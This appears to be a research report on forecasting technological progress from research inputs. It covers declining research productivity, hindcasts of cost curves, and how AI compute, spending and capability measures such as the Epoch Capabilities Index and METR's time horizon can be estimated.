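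An economy-wide figure could mislead if the number of products had grown along with the number of researchers, because each product might still have as many researchers and improve as fast as before. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers to measure semiconductor research. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. For crops, the paper uses the growth of yields per acre and two measures of research, a narrow one covering only better seeds and a broad one that adds protection against weeds and pests.

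The measures of research input and output were different for medicine. For drugs, the input was the research spending of the industry association's members, and the output was the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year, which hardly changed between 1970 and the early 2010s. For cancer and heart disease, the input was the number of scientific papers, or only those reporting clinical trials, and the output was years of life saved by lower death rates.

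| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
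| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers, all papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, all papers | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |

The direction is the same in every row but one. The sizes depend heavily on the measure of research, and cotton even changes sign.

Research productivity doesn't always fall steadily. New drugs per unit of research fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014, leaving an overall fall of a factor of five. For all cancers combined, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then dropped quickly, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. A forecast extrapolated from the record in 1985 would have missed this decline.

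Bloom and colleagues also examined company accounts and found that research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of firms, at about 10 per cent a year on average. According to Nintil, a science and technology blog, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and found the same result.

### Falling productivity and the returns to research effort

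Research productivity has fallen by 6.8 per cent a year in chips, compared with 5.1 per cent for the whole economy. But when a technology grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. The 6.8 per cent is therefore just the growth of the semiconductor industry's research effort, and doesn't show that research has the lowest returns in chips.

A forecaster needs the returns to research effort, r, estimated here by dividing the growth rate of an industry's results by the growth rate of its research. For chips, density grew by 35 per cent and research effort by 6.8 per cent, so r is about 5. For the American economy from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by research growth of 5.15 per cent and get 0.27. Averaged over corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year,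 which gives roughly 0.2 with the narrow measure of research and 0.5 with the broad one.

In the long run, each doubling of research effort multiplies chip density by about 35 and American productivity by about 1.2. Chips had one of the highest returns, but also one of the fastest declines in research productivity, because companies invested heavily in them.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of unit. Quadrupling a chip's density means halving the width of its components, so if Bloom and colleagues had measured width, growth would have been half as fast and r would have been about 2.5. A value of r doesn't carry over from one technology to another, or even between measures of the same technology, so the values for chips and farming can't be used for AI.

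How research is counted matters as much. Below are the results for chips under the different measures of research that Bloom and colleagues tried, with r calculated from their growth rates.

| Research counted | Growth of effort per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor share of each firm's research | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main measure | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad measure, less weight on conglomerates | 7.6% | 4.6 |
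| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its budget grew much faster than the field's. The lowest estimate of r comes from treating Intel's research as if it were the whole industry's. A forecaster who used only one young AI company's budget would make the same mistake.

### Whether the research caused the growth

All of these calculations assume that research effort improves the technology. Dividing one growth rate by another gives a number even if the two are unrelated.

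Alexey Guzey and co-authors raised a related objection in 2021, arguing that the findings of Bloom and colleagues do not hold under other reasonable measures of research, especially for chips. The tables above partly support them. Chip research productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and about 350, depending on which firms are counted. But every version shows a large fall, so the objection is stronger against any particular value of r than against the claim that chips have become harder to improve.

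The choice of cases is another weakness, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledged. They reported only the cases where they trusted the match between research and result. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but could not build a research series that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The reported cases may not be typical of technologies in general, since a technology that draws on many distant fields is hard to match with a research budget.

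Erdil and colleagues tested the assumption directly on US data. They added random shocks to the Jones law of motion so that productivity could fall in some years, as it did between 1976 and 1983. They then searched for the values of λ (the effect of more simultaneous research) and β (how much harder each further improvement gets) that made the 1948–2014 data most probable.

| | Best fit | Standard error |
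|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| r = λ/β, leaving out negative values of λ | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The estimate of r is close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues got by assuming λ = 1, and it is fairly precise if λ is positive. But the data barely establish that λ is positive. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ came out negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress.

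They also compared the fitted model with one in which research has no effect (λ = 0). If research had no effect, chance would produce an improvement in fit at least this large about 13 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they can't reject the hypothesis that research effort made no difference.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have reasons from outside this dataset. They say the same criticism applies to the paper's other cases.

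This seriously reduces the method's precision, but it doesn't show that research has no effect. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, so the data provide very little information for telling cause from coincidence, and a test would often miss a real effect.

There is also outside evidence of the kind Erdil and colleagues ask for. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that nondefence research raised American productivity, using only budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy. The NIH windfalls also suggest a positive effect, although that estimate can't quite rule out zero. Together these studies give good grounds for thinking that λ is above zero, but they don't determine its value, and neither estimates r for a whole technology over decades. The best reading is that research does drive progress and that an r of about a quarter for the American economy is plausible but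 only loosely supported.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to software, including chess programs, with results that bear more directly on AI.

### Duplicated effort

Economists call the duplication that makes λ smaller than one "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1, mainly because dividing research spending by wages already accounts for less talented recruits. They also expected duplication to matter less when research grows gradually than when it doubles in a year. They argued that halving the growth rate of effort would make the fall in research productivity smaller but would not reverse it.

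According to Erdil and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which suggests that duplication is substantial. An earlier meta-analysis by the same economists (2018) found that a larger stock of ideas brings only weakly diminishing returns, which suggests a smaller β than the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy.

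Different combinations of λ and β can give the same r. For example, r is 0.25 both when λ = 1 and β = 4 and when λ = 0.5 and β = 2, so steady growth in research leads to the same long-run growth in the technology in both cases. But if a country doubles its research overnight, the technology's growth rate at first doubles when λ = 1 and rises by only 41 per cent when λ = 0.5.

Halving λ also doubles the time the technology takes to close half the gap to its new growth rate, to about 35 years if effort grows by 4 per cent a year and about 15 months if effort triples every year. Duplication therefore matters most to forecasters when budgets have just jumped or are about to stop growing, because the long-run ratio of growth rates then predicts the next few years poorly.

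## Have research inputs predicted when other technologies arrived?

The estimates so far describe how research and results moved together in the past. A model can describe the past well and still forecast badly, because a flexible equation fits the noise in its data along with the underlying pattern. Economists check for this with a hindcast, in which they fit the model using only the data available up to some past year, forecast the years after it, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

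### Rules based on time and production

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six rules that other researchers had proposed for predicting technology costs. They had 10 to 39 years of annual data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer.

| Rule | What the unit cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
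|---|---|---|
| Moore | The date: cost falls by a constant percentage a year | Close behind Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Wright | Cumulative production: cost falls by a constant percentage each time it doubles | Best |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and past cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
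| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Dropped because its errors were large and erratic |

The hindcasts were necessary because a rule can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. The Nordhaus rule did, which Nagy and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting.

None of the six rules uses research spending. Wright's comes closest to an input-based rule, because cumulative production can serve as a rough measure of the effort put into a technology.

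For each technology and each possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted the rules to the earlier data and forecast every later year, which gave 37,745 errors for the five surviving rules. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at a similar pace for all five. The fitted error curves imply that a typical price forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

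Wright's and Moore's rules performed so similarly because production in almost every industry grew roughly exponentially. Suppose a product gets 10 per cent cheaper every year and its cumulative production doubles every three years. Each doubling then comes with a cost cut of about 27 per cent, so forecasts based on time and on cumulative production agree. If cumulative production started doubling every two years instead, Wright's rule would predict that costs fall by about 15 per cent a year, and Moore's would still predict 10 per cent. Nagy and colleagues had no such change in their data, so they couldn't tell which rule would predict costs correctly after one.

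Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 products and technologies. The production rule did only about as well as the time rule, even when given the true figures for future production. The researchers explained that a forecaster can estimate how strongly cost responds to production only if production grew quickly in some years and slowly in others, but in most industries it grew smoothly.

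Their formula also gives a larger expected error when an input is about to grow faster than it ever has. If production will grow at twice its past rate, a ten-year forecast fitted to five years of steady growth has an expected error about 1.7 times as large as at the old rate. This is true even if the forecaster knows the new rate exactly, because any mistake in the estimated response is multiplied by a larger change in the input.

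Both results also apply to research budgets. A budget that has risen smoothly for decades adds little to a forecast made from the date alone. Erdil and colleagues met the same problem in estimation when they could not reject λ = 0. An input-based forecast should beat a trend mainly when the input departs from its past trend, but its errors are also largest then.

### How the error grows with the horizon

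A forecaster also needs to know how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this, treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate, and the second from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With m = 5, the second term is a fifth of the first at a one-year horizon and four times the first at twenty years.

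Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each from six years of cost data, at horizons of up to 20 years. The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted but were about twice as large as the simple version of the formula implied. Years of fast progress tend to come in a row, and once they allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well.

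The study started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to remove, so the published errors are too small to apply to an untried technology.

The formula gives errors in cost, which can be converted to errors in dates by dividing by the rate of improvement. Faster progress makes a technology's future price harder to predict, but makes it easier to predict when it will reach a given price. Solar modules got about 10 per cent cheaper a year, and with their record of 33 yearly changes, the full formula gives a typical error of a factor of two in price after ten years, or about seven years of progress at the usual rate. DRAM, a type of computer memory, got about 36 per cent cheaper a year, and the same calculation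 gives an error of a factor of six in price but only about four years in the date.

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, and its trend implies about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical 2023 cost of $0.26. After adjusting for inflation, the forecast was nearly 30 per cent too high, which is well within the expected error.

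Other energy forecasts erred in the same direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* scores forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies, made from several earlier dates. Forecasting rules based on time or production did better than the experts, whose ranges contained the true cost much less often. But nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated progress, probably because government policy and market forces had changed the energy sector. Rules fitted to older data could not have included those changes.

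Baumgärtner and Farmer still consider Moore's and Wright's rules the two best statistical methods, and they warn that many past forecasts failed because of overfitting. They expect the two rules' forecasts to diverge soon, since solar deployment cannot keep growing at its present rate much beyond the mid-2030s. Their median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour if costs fall with time, as in Moore's rule, and $12–15 under plausible scenarios if costs fall with cumulative production, as in Wright's. They consider the choice between the rules an open question.

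### Adding research to the cost curve

Farmer and Lafond thought that data on production, patents or research spending would probably improve on their simple method. Energy economists had already put research into cost curves. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, estimated an equation of this form for a range of electricity technologies:

log(cost) = a + b × log(cumulative R&D spending) + k × log(cumulative capacity)

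A second equation modeled the effect of cost on capacity, since cheaper technologies sell better. In most cases, doubling cumulative research cut costs more than doubling capacity did. Leaving research out overstated how much production reduced costs, especially for newer technologies.

These results describe the past, because Jamasb fitted the curves to the whole record and held back no years to test them. The model also has no lag, so it counts research spending in the year it is spent. Jamasb left lags out because they could not be handled properly across so many technologies.

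One forecast of lithium-ion battery prices gave a date, so we can score it. Kittner, Lill and Kammen (2017), in *Energy storage deployment and innovation for the clean energy transition*, modelled prices from 1991 to 2015 using annual production and the cumulative number of international patents, a proxy for research. Each doubling of production was associated with a 16.9 per cent fall in price, and every 100 patents with a further 2 per cent fall. They then assumed that patenting would continue at its recent average rate and used industry experts' forecasts of production. They predicted that electric-vehicle battery packs would cost $124 per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of $108 to $144.

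Lithium-ion packs cost an average of $137 per kWh in 2020, according to BloombergNEF's annual survey, reported in *Battery Pack Prices Cited Below $100/kWh for the First Time in 2020* (2020). That is about $125 in 2015 dollars, which Kittner and colleagues had used, so their forecast was almost exactly right.

This is one success with one technology, and it doesn't show that the patents helped. Patents and production had a correlation of 0.96 over the 25 years, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them lowered the price. A production-only curve fitted the full record slightly better, but Kittner and colleagues preferred the version with patents because the production-only curves gave prices that were too high for 2010–2015. That was sensible, but they chose it after seeing the data for those years.

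The same learning rate can give quite different projections, depending on whether forecasters assume that experience with one design or in one country lowers costs elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), and all the assumptions it compares are defensible.

### Predicting a rate from patents

Fitting a cost curve requires a long record of the technology's own costs. Christopher Magee and his co-workers tried to estimate how fast a technology improves from patents instead.

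*Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes early work by Benson and Magee, who looked for patent features that went with fast progress in 28 fields of technology with known rates of improvement. The patents' citations and publication dates together accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in those rates.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee later found a better predictor, which *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) describes and applies much more widely. It uses the network of citations between American patents. A patent is central if many of the citation chains linking other patents run through it. Older patents and patents in busy fields have more chances to be central, so Triulzi and colleagues compared each patent's centrality score with its scores in randomly rewired versions of the network that kept features such as the number and age of its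 citations. The predictor for a field is the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite, and fields with a higher average improve faster.

This estimate is useful where nobody has a cost series, but it gives only one yearly rate for a whole field. Forecasting a date also requires a separate measurement of the technology's present level. The estimate doesn't show the effect of doubling a research budget either, because patents are a product of research, and a laboratory could raise its spending for some time before the patent network changed.

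### Drug pipelines

Drug development is unusual because regulators require every company to go through the same stages. A compound goes through phase 1, 2 and 3 trials in turn, and then the regulator decides whether to approve it. A forecaster who counts the compounds at each stage knows a good deal about approvals over the next several years.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, calculated success rates and durations from 406,038 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds, covering 2000 to 2015. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses rates from a related project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project the launch of new treatments. The rates in the table are from that forecast, but the table's numbers of compounds and waiting times are invented.

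| Current stage | Compounds | Chance of approval | Expected approvals | Years until approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 | 10.8% | 5.4 | About 8 |
| Phase 2 | 30 | 16.0% | 4.8 | About 6 |
| Phase 3 | 10 | 44.1% | 4.4 | About 3 |

The forecast is about 15 approvals over eight years, with a typical error of only three or four if the compounds succeed or fail independently. For a company with one compound in phase 3, the same rates give a 44 per cent chance of approval, which would take about three years.

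This method uses the number of compounds as its input. A forecast from research budgets would have to account for the large swings in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for new drugs. Counting compounds avoids most of that problem, but only for compounds already in trials. Beyond about eight years, the forecaster in the example would have to guess how many new compounds will enter trials.

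Averages across all drugs can also mislead when applied to a particular field or disease. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an industry analysis of 2006–2015 in which 9.6 per cent of all drug candidates won approval, but only 6.2 per cent of psychiatric ones did. The gap was much larger for Alzheimer's disease. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* counts 54 compounds that went through phase 3 between 2002 and 2012, excluding those still in it, and only one was approved. At the 44 per cent rate in the table, about 24 would have been. The stages and the definition of success were the same as for other drugs, but researchers did not understand Alzheimer's well enough for the record of other drugs to apply.

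### A rate or a date

Inputs predicted best where projects pass through fixed stages, success means the same thing from year to year, and there are many similar projects to average over. Drug development as a whole meets all three conditions, but Alzheimer's drugs alone include too few similar projects. Batteries have no fixed stages, but a kilowatt-hour of storage is a stable unit and the market was growing steadily. Television sets are a poor case even for a simple trend, because modern sets differ so much from early ones that price alone understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond, whose data included televisions, thought better units of measurement would have reduced their errors.

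Cost curves and patent networks predict how fast a whole field improves. That rate averages over many inventions, so the failure of any one matters little, whereas the date of a particular product depends on one project succeeding. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checks the technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs over the years, finds the record poor, and suggests that tracking rates of improvement would work better.

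Forecasting when an AI capability will arrive falls between extrapolating a steady trend and predicting an invention. If the measure of the capability improves smoothly and the target level lies on its trend, the date follows from the rate of improvement. At the rates seen in solar modules or memory chips, a ten-year forecast has an error of several years. If reaching the target takes an invention that nobody has made yet, the problem looks more like forecasting progress against Alzheimer's.

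Cancer researchers have tried to use publication counts to date when technologies matured. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the cumulative number of papers on each technology, and treats the point where growth slows most sharply as the date the technology became established. The curve could not be fitted to three of the technologies, apparently because their literature was still growing exponentially. The method therefore gives no date for these young technologies, for which a forecast would have been most useful.

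## How well can the inputs and outputs of AI research be measured?

Economists who studied American farming could use public research budgets going back to 1890. In AI, competing private companies hold most of the records, and the useful ones cover only a few years. Some published figures come from company accounts, some come from leaks to the press, and many are estimates that outsiders made from electricity use and chip prices.

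Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like AI companies to publish. The list includes how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Spending and staff

Spending is the easiest input to track. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year.

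*The Information* reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20 per cent either way in these figures. The 2026 figures are more certain because Anthropic disclosed its finances when it filed to go public.

Only part of a laboratory's compute spending pays for research. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of which went to research and development. An estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. A laboratory can move chips between research and serving customers within days, so total compute spending can grow at a different rate from research spending for quite a while.

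Headcount is probably the weakest of the input series. At the leading laboratories it has grown about two- to threefold a year, more slowly than compute spending. Staff counts mix researchers with salespeople and lawyers, and at a company that doubles every year, half the staff have been there for less than a year. The counts also leave out AI systems, which now do some of the research.

### Chips

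Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because older chips will become a negligible part of it.

The world's total AI compute is a poor measure of any one laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Their share has been rising, so their compute has grown faster than the total, which can't continue once they hold most of the chips.

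Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute of individual companies. For OpenAI it starts from electrical power, because the company disclosed its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia, its main supplier, was selling, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation. If 60 per cent of the chips Nvidia sold that year, by power draw, were H100s and 40 per cent were older A100s, Epoch AI would count 100 megawatts of new capacity as 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s. It divides these figures by the power a server needs per chip to get the number of chips, then converts every type into H100-equivalents using the low-precision operations per second on its specification sheet.

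OpenAI had an estimated 384,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range for the second figure of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI checked this separately by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, and got 506,000 and 1.64 million. The two estimates for 2025 are close, but the estimates for 2024 differ enough that the first method implies 4.5-fold growth during 2025 and the second implies 3.2-fold. Growth rates matter more than levels for input-based forecasting, and in this case they are also less certain.

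The Anthropic estimate has a weaker basis. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's, or used different accounting. Epoch AI's figure of somewhat over a million H100-equivalents is still plausible, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000.

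OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in which chips count as theirs. Cloud providers sell access to both companies' models. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve those customers, but before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used. Counting these chips differently would change the estimates by 10 to 25 per cent.

### Why spending growth is not input growth

Bloom and colleagues converted research budgets into numbers of researchers by dividing by a wage. Economists call a price used this way a deflator. No single deflator suits an AI laboratory, because the prices of its two main purchases, computation and researchers' labor, move in opposite directions. The price of a given amount of computation falls as chips improve. Epoch AI puts the cost of renting an H100 chip for a year at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Meanwhile, the pay of AI researchers has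 risen.

A hypothetical laboratory triples its research budget in a year, while the price of compute falls by 30 per cent and researchers' pay rises by 50 per cent.

| | First year | Second year | Growth in spending | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $60 million | $200 million | 3.3-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Researchers | $40 million | $100 million | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Total | $100 million | $300 million | 3-fold | Depends on how the two are combined |

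Suppose the laboratory's algorithmic efficiency also triples each year and everything keeps growing at these rates. Its returns to research effort, r, would then be 1 if we measured effort in dollars, about 0.7 in compute and about 2.2 in researchers.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while its estimated computing capacity rose between 3.2- and 4.5-fold. Part of the difference arises because spending is a total for the whole year, while capacity is estimated for the last day of the year.

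Compute doesn't always get cheaper for the buyer, either. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's filings, says the company's $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term compute, at prices well above those in multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent more in that quarter than in the first half of the year, but its compute can't have grown as much as its bill. If short-term chips cost 50 per cent more, for example, the $5 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought under a long contract. Without the actual prices, outsiders can only guess how much to adjust the spending figures.

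### Experiments and final runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and a larger share at two Chinese companies. The rest can loosely be called experiment compute.

An error in the estimated share of compute used for training changes the training estimate proportionally much more than the experiment estimate. If OpenAI's true training share was 20 per cent, its training compute was twice the estimate, but its experiment compute falls only from 90 per cent of the total to 80. Experiment compute can therefore be estimated more reliably from a company's total budget, even though no company reports it regularly.

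Changes in the share of research compute used for final training runs are a bigger problem. If a laboratory's research compute triples every year for two years while that share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, its training compute grows 18-fold and its experiment compute eightfold. Denain and Wu's figures for three companies can't show whether the share is rising at any of them. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of the time horizon assumed that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, which nobody outside the laboratories can check.

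In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures on its compute allocation, along with measures of how much research its AI systems do and how people oversee them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of research compute between 13 and 20 July, and research led by AI systems took about 12 per cent. Neither figure gives the share used by final training runs. Both also cover a single week, and the shares will differ depending on whether a large training run is under way. Monthly figures that showed final training runs separately would fill one of the largest gaps in the data.

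### Training compute after Anthropic's disclosure

The longest input series in AI is the training compute of individual models. Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2018 for the largest training runs, and about fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models. Developers used to publish enough detail to calculate a model's training compute, but most of the leading ones have stopped. Outsiders now estimate it by multiplying a guess at the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the time the chips were busy. The number of chips alone can be very uncertain, as it is for GPT-4.5.

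On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

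If the estimates had always been too high by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right, but the error has probably grown because the early figures came from the developers and the recent ones are guesses. Suppose the estimates show training compute growing fourfold a year for four years, or 256-fold in all. If the first estimate is correct and the last is three times too high, the true growth is 85-fold, or about threefold a year. An analyst using these estimates would also credit compute with progress that came from better algorithms, and so underestimate the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

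This disclosure isn't enough to correct the series, since Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models and no figure for any single model. The size of the error in estimates for other companies is also unknown. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, estimates for those companies may be more accurate than the ones for Anthropic.

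Kaplan's explanation is another reason for caution about this series. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without a single run of more than 10²⁶ operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it. If he is right, a forecaster should put more weight on a laboratory's total research compute than on the size of its training runs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people judge its efficiency, but the disclosure also exposes it to tighter regulation, since McCandlish wants the legal threshold for large developers' models lowered to 10²⁵ operations.

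### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Outputs are difficult to measure for another reason, which is that AI systems outgrow the tests. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can't distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI links through the models that took more than one of them. The method comes from educational testing, where it is known as item response theory. In simplified form:

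expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model should score 50 per cent when the two are equal. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73 per cent, one at 170 should score 95 per cent and one at 190 should score 99 per cent. The last two models differ by 20 points in capability but are hard to tell apart on this benchmark, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks to compare them.

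A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no benchmark in common. They can still be placed on one scale if some models from 2024 and 2025 were tested on both the old and new benchmarks, because those models' scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are. The reliability of the comparison depends on this overlap.

The formula doesn't fix the index's units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the organisation set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. It could have chosen 30 and 50 and predicted the same benchmark scores. A "10 per cent rise in ECI" is therefore meaningless, and nobody can calculate an elasticity for the index as economists do for crop yields or chip density. Forecasters can still estimate how many points come with each doubling of an input.

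Even that assumes a point is the same size everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. It also argues that people write new benchmarks with existing models in mind, so a change in the trend may partly come from a change in the tests. These objections don't rule out forecasting when a model will reach 190 on the index, which is a definite event, but they weaken any claim about how much better that model will be.

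Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, internally. The independent reference page *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI system, it then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Hours have a true zero, so percentage growth and doubling times make sense, as they do for chip density.

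METR has few long tasks, so its estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers between three and four doublings, or about two years of progress at the 2019 to 2025 rate of a little less than two doublings a year. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses.

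The choice of statistical model also matters more as AI systems approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent, and those of earlier systems by less. Such a correction changes the estimated growth rate as well as the latest value.

In November 2026 METR reported that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design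 new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is possible in much of programming and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction. METR's original tasks could be checked this way, and Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress also concentrate on such tasks. Forecasts of the time horizon therefore apply to well-specified tasks, and a system that can do a month of such work may still be unable to plan a month of research.

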